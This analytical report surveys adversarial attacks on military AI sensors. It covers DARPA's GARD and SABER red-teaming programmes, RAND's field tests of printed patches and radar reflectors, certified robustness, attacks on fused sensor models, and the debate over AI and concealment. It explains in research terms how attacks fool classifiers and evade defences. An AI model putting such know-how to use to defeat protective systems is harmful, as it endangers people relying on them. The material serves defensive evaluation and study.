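In 2019 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). The programme's description, quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019), called the field "increasingly pessimistic" because defences might prove much harder to develop than attacks. *DARPA aims to develop defenses to thwart attempts to deceive machine learning* (Iriarte, 2019) reported that existing defences protected against attacks their designers had chosen in advance but failed against others.

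Part of the problem is that a tester can only report how a model did against the attacks the tester tried. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of those attacks, then

$$\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \text{accuracy}(a) \;\ge\; \text{accuracy against the best possible attack}$$

The measured accuracy on the left is an upper limit, and a tester who tries only weak attacks sets it too high.

A defence can also seem stronger in testing than it is. Most attacks find a damaging change to an image by following the slope of the model's error, which shows how each pixel affects that error. A defence that rounds off pixel values or makes random choices can flatten or scramble the slope, so the search fails. Images that would fool the model still exist, and a tester who knows how the defence works can get around it.

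In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences newly accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They wrote attacks tailored to each of the seven and broke six completely and one partly, while staying within the limits that the designers had set for an attacker. Two years later Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke 13 more. They had picked these as teaching examples, so the result doesn't show how often defences fail in general. But the designers of these 13 had already tried to test them against an attacker who adapts, which suggests that people are poor at attacking their own work.

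GARD responded by building testing tools. Its researchers, from organisations including IBM, Google, the University of Chicago and the non-profit MITRE, released a virtual test range called Armory, a library of attacks and defences, and a set of images for studying physical patches. Google Research added "test dummies", deliberately flawed defences that imitate common designs, so that researchers can practise finding the faults. DARPA (2021) describes all four tools. Bruce Draper, who then led the programme, compared the approach to cryptography, where designers publish their systems and let others try to break them.

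DARPA's GARD programme wound down in 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for it that fiscal year and nothing for the next. Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said in CSIS's *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024) that GARD had produced state-of-the-art defences and passed some of them to the Pentagon's AI office. DARPA's public summary, *GARD*, lists the testing tools but gives no figure for how well the defences worked.

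### How much accuracy survives an attack

The most common public test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of object, including ships. Testers run a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack, which can change each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range, the same limit that Wickramasinghe and colleagues used on radar images. Without an attack, the best models identify nearly every picture correctly. In 2024, Brian Bartoldson, James Diffenderfer and colleagues reported a model that identified about 74% correctly under attack, three percentage points more than the previous best.

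They also estimated how far larger models and more training data could raise the 74% score, and found that it would level off at about 90%. Their estimate for people shown the altered pictures that had fooled the model was also about 90%, because some of the pictures no longer looked like what their labels said. The gap between 74% and 90% is a real weakness of the models. The 74% score is also an upper limit, because every model faces the same four attacks and a tailored attack might lower it.

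A certified guarantee removes the need to try every attack, because it is a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The usual method is randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image that did little against the distortion attack on radar classifiers. If the winning answer appears in a share $p_A$ of the copies and the runner-up in a share $p_B$, the guarantee covers any change smaller than

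$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1. For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and shares of 84% and 16%, $R$ is about 0.5. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the picture harder to recognise.

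In 2022 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 71% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 values, so a change of that size spread evenly would alter each value by

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13% of the brightness range. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels covers half a percent of the picture. If it changed every value beneath it by half the brightness range, the total change would be about 13.9, or 28 times the radius. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover paint or a printed panel.

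Other guarantees cover patches. In 2022, Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal reported a method that moves a mask across the picture, so that at least one masked copy hides the whole patch, and checks whether the copies get the same label. It certified 62% of ImageNet test pictures against a square patch covering up to 2% of the picture, wherever it was placed. Adding a patch is much closer to what a ship's crew could do. But the defender has to assume a maximum patch size, and the result applies to labelling a photograph, which is easier than finding a small ship in a wide scene.

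### RAND's case that the threat is exaggerated

All these figures assume that the attacker can get the altered image to the model. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a study from the American research institute RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined whether an enemy could do so in war. They concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to American military systems than academic research implies.

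In their scenario, the United States searches for a valuable enemy asset using cameras, satellite-style radar and intercepted signals, and the enemy tries to hide it. The team assumed the enemy has no access to American networks, arguing that an intruder with that access could launch more destructive attacks than altering pixels. The enemy therefore has to change the object itself or the signal it sends.

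The camera test used a Jeep in high desert country. The team computed patches with full knowledge of three detectors, and in altered images the patches reduced detection almost to zero. They then printed the patches and had a drone film the Jeep from up to 120 metres. The patches confused the detectors at low altitude but stopped working above about 30 metres, when the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. At realistic distances, the team estimated, a patch would have to be the size of a football field. Even a patch that worked in 99% of frames would let the detector find the vehicle regularly in video of 30 frames per second:

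$$\frac{1}{30 \times 0.01} \approx 3.3\ \text{seconds between detections}$$

In the radar test, the team added simulated reflectors to images of vehicles. The detector's score fell from 57 to 32 out of 100 with a reflector on each vehicle, but stayed at 57 with reflectors scattered at random. After retraining on images with reflectors, the detector scored 56. A bright reflector would also draw an analyst's attention to the place the enemy wanted to hide.

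The third test supports the argument that simple deception can work as well as a computed attack. A speaker-recognition program correctly identified the speaker in 82% of voice recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70% under a computed attack, 56% with ordinary static and 32% with another simple change to the recording.

Together, the tests strongly suggest that an enemy who wants to hide something with a computed pattern needs a good copy of the model, a pattern large enough for the camera's distance, and a favourable viewing angle, which the enemy doesn't control. The pattern also has to work while other sensors observe the same object, and the defender can make it useless by retraining the model after noticing it. Zhang and colleagues at RAND failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the papers showed only the best examples.

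### Replies to RAND

RAND's own experiment on attacker knowledge weakens the first step. The team trained a small network on CIFAR-10 that classified 73% of pictures correctly, then attacked it with five levels of knowledge.

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters | 8% |
| Training data and network design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
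| Network design only | 15% |
| Neither | 18% |

Keeping the attacker completely ignorant of the network preserved only ten percentage points of accuracy. The attacker could change every pixel, and the network had no defence, so the result may exaggerate how well attacks transfer in the field. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems are protected because attackers need to know a lot about them. Two other ways of keeping the attacker ignorant had drawbacks. Splitting the training data to create spare models produced weaker models, which scored 10–12% against an attacker who knew nothing, compared with 18% for a single model. Scrambling the pixels before classification weakened the attacks but reduced normal accuracy by 20%.

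The 30-metre limit applies only to the patches, camera and detectors in that test. Woo and Lee's printed roof patch sharply reduced a detector's confidence from about 40 metres. RAND's argument about scale is much stronger for satellite pictures.

The 3.3-second figure assumes that errors in successive frames are independent, as the team acknowledged. Two frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same view, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. If only one view every ten seconds were effectively independent, the average wait would be 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

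RAND wrote that very large patches are feasible only for targets that seldom move. A warship in port fits that description better than a moving Jeep does. A frigate 125 metres long and 15 metres wide takes up as much as a third of an American football field, and its crew could not cover the guns and antennas with a patch.

The comparison of voice attacks also favours the simple methods, because the team tested the computed attack on software that recognises speakers, although it was designed to fool transcription software. The results are good evidence that crude changes work, but weak evidence that computed ones work less well.

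The study also left out two important cases: decoys that flood a system with false targets, and attacks through computer networks. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) agrees with RAND that much academic research on adversarial examples ignores operational conditions, but argues that ordinary cyber attacks on the AI components are often more practical if the attacker can get into the system. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls such attacks "of high consequence" and describes strong cyber defence as the first protection against them.

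RAND concludes only that neural networks add little to the ways an enemy can already hide from a sensor. A navy that buys a classifier also needs to know how well it works against static, reflectors and paint. Testing against these is more urgent because they are cheaper than computed patterns.

RAND's main remedy, combining sensors, needs testing too. RAND examined the 2018 accident in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Two of the car's three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its label for her at least six times, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. RAND recommends that a system keep tracking an object even when its label changes. That would also help against patterns that make a ship's label change from one frame to the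 next.

### SABER and tests in the field

DARPA is more cautious than RAND. DARPA's *SABER* describes the risks to battlefield AI as "largely unknown" because nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) treats laboratory results as a poor guide to real operations, because laboratory researchers control the data and can see inside the model. SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) is a 24-month programme to assess the battlefield risks by attacking working systems.

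*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a programme in which a red team, a group that plays the enemy, attacks existing systems provided by blue teams. The red team can combine physical objects, adversarial examples, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. The paper sets out two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail its reconnaissance or strike missions.

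In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, the army officer who manages the SABER programme, said that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An enemy can also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the software that runs the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) counts tampering with that software as a valid attack, so SABER includes the intruder that RAND left out. An attack that only jams a radio link does not count, because it has to make the AI itself go wrong.

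SABER scores the red team as follows:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}, \qquad P = \frac{N}{B}$$

$B$ is the system's performance without an attack and $N$ is its performance under attack. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a common scale, and the weights $\theta$ sum to one. The red team should raise its score by 20% by the sixth month of an exercise and aim for 40% by the ninth.

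Suppose a vehicle averages 20 km/h normally and 12 km/h under attack, so $P = 0.6$. With $T$ and $C$ both at 0.5 and equal weights, $R$ is about 1.88. If the red team then halves its preparation time, $R$ rises by almost 19%, to 2.22, even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. This is reasonable for measuring a red team, since a quicker attack is a greater threat. A buyer who wants to know how safe the vehicle is should look at $P$ separately.

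In February 2026 DARPA awarded contracts of $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin (BidPulsar, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026) and $3.9 million to BAE Systems (Military Aerospace, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. If the 24 months began in February, the first exercise would end in early 2027 and the second towards the end of that year. DARPA does not seem to have published results yet.

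Neither exercise involves a ship, sonar or satellite radar. Bastian argues that the red team's methods can apply to other systems because the vehicle and the drone differ in viewpoint, sensors and movement. That is plausible for a sea drone that steers by camera, but much less so for a model that detects submarines by sound.

### Retraining as a defence

RAND drew a lesson from the contest between radar and jamming in the Second World War. Each side repeatedly defeated the other's equipment, and the side that noticed this and replaced its own equipment sooner gained an advantage. The US Navy has tried to speed up this cycle for software that finds mines.

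The US Navy uses underwater drones with target-recognition models to look for mines, but these models were slow to adapt to new waters or enemy tactics. In 2022 the Navy started Project AMMO with the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Five companies built tools to monitor a model in use, retrain it on new data and send the new version back to the drones. DIU's *Fiddler Labs — AMMO* lists adversarial activity as one reason the models need fast updates.

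Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports the Navy and DIU's claim that the time needed to update the target recognition models fell by 97%, from six months to a few days. The Navy used the tools at an exercise in autumn 2023. According to a statement published by Domino, one of the five suppliers, the partners collected sensor data there, trained new models against a wider range of threats and put them into use. Domino and another supplier, Fiddler AI, also advertise the improvement. All of these parties have an interest in the project's success, and the published figure measures only speed, not the accuracy of the retrained models.

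Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported a further award after the prototype and said the project was expanding beyond mines.

Faster retraining helps only once someone notices the deception. Suppose an opponent changes its methods every $D$ days, and the defender takes $d$ days to notice and $r$ days to retrain. The share of the time that the model is out of date is

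$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{d + r}{D}\right)$$

If a change comes every 60 days and takes 20 days to notice, a model that takes six months to update never catches up. If the update takes five days, the model is out of date about 42% of the time, and even an instant update would leave it out of date 33% of the time. After the improvement that the Navy reports, noticing the change would take longer than updating the model.

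Deception is hardest to notice when it hides something, as RAND's team pointed out, because a missed mine produces no report for anyone to check. The team recommends that people regularly look for patterns in the model's failures. For mines, this could mean sending a second drone with a different sensor over part of the area where the first found no mines.

An update can also make a model worse. For example, the sonar detector that Aubard and colleagues retrained missed more objects afterward. A system that sends out new models within days can spread such a mistake just as quickly, so the Navy would need to test each version on older types of mine as well as the new one before sending it to the drones.

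## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Fast retraining helps only after someone notices a deception, so it matters how people noticed it in each of the nine cases. In the table, "operational" means someone used the deception outside a test. "Field test" means researchers tried it with real objects and sensors, and "simulation" means they altered recorded data or calculated the effect.

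| Case | Sensor or data deceived | What the deceiver controlled | Knowledge needed | Intended target | What exposed or defeated it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented warship tracks | AIS on public websites | Messages reaching the websites | AIS format, warships' identity numbers | Probably the public and governments | Satellite images of empty sea; a pattern in the messages | Operational |
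| False satellite signals | GNSS receivers, and AIS through them | A radio transmitter | How satellite signals work | Often drones or missiles, probably | Many ships jumping together | Operational |
| Tankers' false positions | AIS | The ship's own broadcast | What insurers and traders check | Insurers, traders, regulators | Radar images; distant shore antennas | Operational |
| Painted warships | Cameras | Paint, one built imitation | How the ship looks to an attacker | Disputed | Older pictures, radar | Operational, effect unmeasured |
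| Decoys | Radar and sonar in weapons | Echoes and noise near the ship | What the weapon measures | Missiles and torpedoes | Drift, too simple an echo | Operational; newer classifiers mostly in simulation |
| Attacks on radar-image models | Synthetic aperture radar | Pixels or simulated reflectors | The model or a similar one | Neural networks | Filtering, for some pixel changes | Simulation |
| Attacks on sonar models | Ship noise, sonar images | Simulated sound or image files | The model, and exact positions for the sound | Neural networks | A line still visible in the spectrogram | Simulation |
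| Attacks on camera models | Cameras | Patterns added to photographs | The model or a similar one | Neural networks | Distance; a second detector | Simulation; field tests on cars only |
| RAND's tests on land | Camera, radar, voice recordings | Printed patches, simulated reflectors, altered recordings | The model, for the patches | Detectors, speaker recognition | Height above about 30 metres; retraining | Field test for the camera, otherwise simulation |

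None of the five operational deceptions required knowledge of a neural network. Decoys come closest, because their designers need to know what the weapon measures. The only publicly known attacks made with full knowledge of a model are by researchers, but armed forces are preparing to deceive AI too. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes Chinese troops learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an opponent's AI misidentifies them.

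In the operational cases, it is often certain that a deception took place but rarely clear what effect it had. The *MSC Antonia*'s track was false, for example, but its part in the grounding is uncertain. The experiments measure the effect of a deception precisely, but few of them show that anyone could produce it at sea. The October 1973 war comes closest to showing both a deception used at sea and its effect, since about 50 missiles missed boats that used chaff and jamming.

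In most operational cases, the best evidence came from a sensor that observed the ship itself. Satellite images exposed the invented warships and the tankers, and the dark paint on Russian frigates hardly affected radar. But analysts found regional GNSS spoofing from AIS data alone, because one transmitter gave many ships the same error. Bergman found most of the invented tracks through a pattern the forger had left in the messages. A more careful forger could avoid this, but would find it harder to put a ship in a satellite image.

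Exposing the deception usually took longer than a crew or a missile has to react. Bergman published his findings almost a year after the first false tracks, and SkyTruth analysed the *Skipper* after the Coast Guard had boarded it. That is fast enough for enforcing sanctions, but a decoy has to work for only a minute or so, and recognising it the next day is too late to matter to the ship's crew.

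The table can't show how often deception fails, because it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

### When a second sensor helps

A calculation with invented numbers shows why the independent sensor mattered so much. Suppose a missile's radar picks up objects that are equally likely to be ships or decoys, and that it responds to 95% of ships and 80% of decoys. Out of 1,000 of each, it responds to 950 ships and 800 decoys, so the probability that a response comes from a real ship is

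$$\frac{950}{950 + 800} \approx 0.54$$

Now add an infrared camera that responds to 90% of ships and only 10% of decoys, with errors independent of the radar's. It responds to 855 of the 950 ships and 80 of the 800 decoys, so the probability rises to

$$\frac{855}{855 + 80} \approx 0.91$$

If the opponent improves the decoys so that the camera responds to 80% of them, 640 decoys pass both sensors and the probability is

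$$\frac{855}{855 + 640} \approx 0.57$$

The camera is also informative when it doesn't respond. The table gives the probability of a real ship in both situations.

| Camera responds to | Both sensors respond | Only the radar responds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of decoys | 91% | 12% |
| 80% of decoys | 57% | 37% |

The camera alone would have given 90% against the simple decoys, so the radar added only about one percentage point. Fusion helped because one sensor measured something the decoy did not copy, so a second radar with the same weakness would have been nearly useless.

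The defender may not know that the decoys have improved. The fusion software would then still report 91%, and a commander who fired whenever both sensors responded would be aiming at decoys 43% of the time instead of 9%. Using more decoys also lowers the 91%, which falls to 68% with five of the simple decoys for every ship.

The calculation also assumes that the sensors make independent errors. If exactly the same decoys fooled both the radar and the camera, the 57% would fall to 52%, which is hardly better than guessing. A second GNSS receiver on a ship's bridge, for example, shares the first one's errors.

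Fusion also does little against a disguised boat like those Reifschneider studied, unless it includes evidence of how the boat moves.

### Fused models under attack

Many modern systems combine the sensors inside a neural network, which learns from examples how much weight to give each source. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when an attacker alters one of three sources. For driving, the network had to detect cars using a camera image, a depth map from a laser scanner and one calculated from a pair of cameras. The attacker had full knowledge of the network and could change each value in one source by up to about 6% of its range.

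The scores below are average precision for cars, out of 100. The last column is for a network that never received the attacked source.

| Source attacked | Ordinary fusion | Fusion trained to find the odd source | Other two sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 90.6 | – |
| Camera image | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Laser depth map | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 |
| Depth map from paired cameras | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 |

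The two untouched sources contained almost all the information needed to find the cars, but the ordinary network still failed. Averaging the outputs of three separate networks, a kind of vote, failed just as badly. This is probably because the outputs have no fixed upper limit, so an attack can push one far enough to outweigh the other two. Bayes' rule has the same weakness. If two sensors each favour "ship" by 10 to 1 and a third wrongly favours "no ship" by 1,000 to 1, the combined odds are 10 to 1 against a ship.

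The defence adds a small network that compares the sources and estimates which one, if any, disagrees with the others. Write $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_3$ for its estimated probabilities that each source is the altered one, and $o_4$ for the probability that none is. The system then mixes four versions of the combined evidence:

$$z = o_1 e_1 + o_2 e_2 + o_3 e_3 + o_4 e_4$$

Here $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ each leave out one source, and $e_4$ uses all three. If the small network assigns a high probability to the camera image being inconsistent with the other two sources, nearly all the weight goes to $e_1$, which does not use the camera.

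Yang and colleagues attacked the defended network with full knowledge of the defence, a test many earlier defences had failed. But each attack searched for a damaging change in only ten steps, and a longer search might find worse ones. The defence also depends on sources that largely give the same information. On kitchen videos, where the sources were picture, motion and sound, the small network was right between 67% and 89% of the time, compared with 94% to 98% in the driving test. Sensors at sea probably overlap less than those on a car, since AIS gives a ship's name and radar gives its length.

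The attacks altered the data from each source separately. On a real road, a pattern painted on a car would change the camera image and probably also the depth map from the paired cameras, so two of the three sources could be wrong at once.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested cruder disturbances on five driving models that combine camera and radar. They blurred or distorted the camera images, or else changed the radar data by adding false points, removing real ones or corrupting distances. Strong vertical blur cut the scores of the two object detectors by about 25%. The worst radar disturbance cut them by 4% and 8%.

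This doesn't mean that the models were good at rejecting false radar data. They usually proposed objects from the camera image first and then kept only the radar points that matched, so they made little use of the radar. If a pattern hid a boat from the camera of a port's system built this way, the system would discard the boat's radar echo too. The camera and radar disturbances also have no common scale, so the percentages don't show which sensor is easier to attack.

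An attack can also target several sensors at once. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on self-driving cars, lists a 2021 study that made physical objects hard for both cameras and laser scanners to detect. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2024 study that used a single object to attack camera, laser scanner and radar simultaneously. An object's shape affects all three sensors, so their errors need not be independent.

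Other results are more favourable to fusion. In *TriFusion-AE* (2025), a model that combined laser data with images, depth and text resisted noise and computed attacks better than models with one source. Extra sources can help, but a buyer can't assume they do. *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training* (2025) found that sources differ widely in how easily an attacker can exploit them, and that attacks focused on the weaker ones do more damage. Testing each source in turn would show which are weaker.

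The evidence on ships is thinner and involves no attacker. *SMART-Ship* (2025) compared detectors on images of ships in port and found that adding radar to optical images gave no clear overall advantage, although it helped in some difficult scenes. The test included no deception, so its average result does not show how much radar would help against a painted ship.

### Does better sensing favour the finder or the hider?

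Military analysts disagree about whether better sensors and AI will make it harder to hide. Much of the argument concerns nuclear weapons. A country deters a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate, and submarines and mobile missile launchers survive a first strike mainly by being hard to find.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, argue that hiding military forces is getting harder. Their 2017 Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, contrasts the 1991 Gulf War, when the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles, with today's radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. It also notes that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

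Press (2023) adds in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that sensors can now monitor a place continuously, which reveals an enemy's habits as well as its position. Press accepts that early AI was vulnerable to spoofing but expects this to matter less as models train on more recordings of submarines and launchers.

The cases support Press's point about continuous observation, since the anchored tankers and the painted submarine looked suspicious only over time. Press's answer on spoofing is weaker. Training radar classifiers against one kind of attack gave them almost no protection against another, and more data mostly reduces errors on inputs like those a model has already seen.

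Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI may help the hider more than the finder. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) reason that the hider knows the truth about its own forces. It can record them in as much detail as it likes and use AI to plan decoys, false radio traffic and movements that fit together. Geist and Blumenthal call such planning software "fog of war machines". The finder has to learn from noisy, incomplete data, some of which the hider has supplied.

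Geist developed the argument in the book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Lin's favourable review, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), gives two separate reasons why more sensors may not be enough. Data can be false, and deciding which to distrust requires a theory that the data alone can't supply. Combining the data can also take more computing than there is time for.

Ship tracking shows how the second problem arises. Suppose three satellite images, taken at different times, each show the same 20 contacts, and software has to decide which contacts are the same ship. The number of ways to link them is

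$$(20!)^2 \approx 6 \times 10^{36}$$

With 20 decoys added, there are $(40!)^2$, or about $7 \times 10^{95}$, possible sets of links. For three or more images, no known method quickly finds the best set in every case.

Lin qualifies this argument, since the mathematical result concerns the worst case and ordinary situations may be much easier. In the ship example, a vessel can't cover 500 kilometres in an hour, so most links are impossible and the software can ignore them. Approximate answers may also be good enough if the assumptions behind them are right. None of the deceptions in the table succeeded because a computer ran out of time, so the cases at sea support Geist's point about false data much more than the one about computing time.

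Geist also argues that forecasts of easy detection often assume the hider does nothing in response, whereas bomber crews responded to radar with chaff, jamming and low flying. Lin finds this argument vitally important. Press replies, in a footnote that names Geist, that even sceptics accept that the operators of nuclear forces will be less confident that their forces can survive. Geist and Blumenthal disagree with Press about who will find whom, but they also expect confidence to fall and the world to become more nervous, because neither side will know what the other is hiding.

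Recent work has added arguments on both sides. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a RAND report that Geist co-wrote, recommends that the American military use AI for deception. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report describes software that directs swarms of decoys and times movements for when no satellite is overhead. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a country with a large lead in AI could undermine a rival's deterrent. In another essay, Pimpale accepts that defenders can add tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but thinks the side with better AI would respond faster. Neither argument is based on a measured contest between deception and detection.

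The dispute is sharpest over submarines. David Stupples, an engineering professor, expects AI to make the ocean transparent. Asia Times reports Chinese articles claiming that a layered detection system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a British defence institute, replied that this would need many connected sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the targets sound. In testimony on China's "Transparent Oceans" project, Horowitz (2026) called any conclusions tentative because so little information is public.

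The case against transparent oceans looks stronger for now. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Snyder and Pelopidas argued that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines vulnerable. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and only gradually. Sanchez considers a serious threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Submarines may even be getting harder to detect, since *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) calculated that warming is shortening the range of acoustic detection in most of the areas it studied.

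### Which cases bear on the dispute

The cases of the tankers and the frigates at Novorossiysk suggest that the side searching for ships has an advantage over the side hiding them, but only for surface ships. Satellites can detect a large ship, and a frigate in port is in a known place, while neither is true of a submarine at sea.

A disarming strike also sets a much higher standard than sanctions enforcement. An investigator who exposes nine tankers in ten is doing well. If a navy could locate each of ten missile submarines with a probability of 90%, and the searches were independent, its chance of locating all ten at once would be

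$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The 1973 war is evidence in the hider's favour. It also fits Lin's point about countermeasures, since the Israeli navy had prepared its defences after an earlier loss to the same type of missile. The Strait of Hormuz is weaker evidence, because the US Navy was still counting ships that had disappeared from AIS.

Only the sonar studies deal with the sounds that submarine hunters rely on, and they suggest a smaller advantage for the finder than Press expects. Accuracy on unfamiliar ships improved only slowly as the number of recorded ships grew. These were surface vessels, though, and a navy may have much better data on submarines. The simulated submarine test is also weak evidence for the hider, because the deceiver in it knew far more than a real crew would.

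The radar experiments on army vehicles are relevant to mobile missile launchers. The simulated reflectors in *SAIPAS* changed a vehicle's label without hiding it, so an analyst would still know that something was there.

In RAND's 2022 tests, computed patterns added little to an enemy's ways of hiding, which seems to contradict Geist. But the tests did not include decoys that flood a system with false targets, which are central to the "fog of war machines" in RAND's 2026 report. Both can be right if an opponent gains more from many cheap false targets than from a pattern designed to fool one model.
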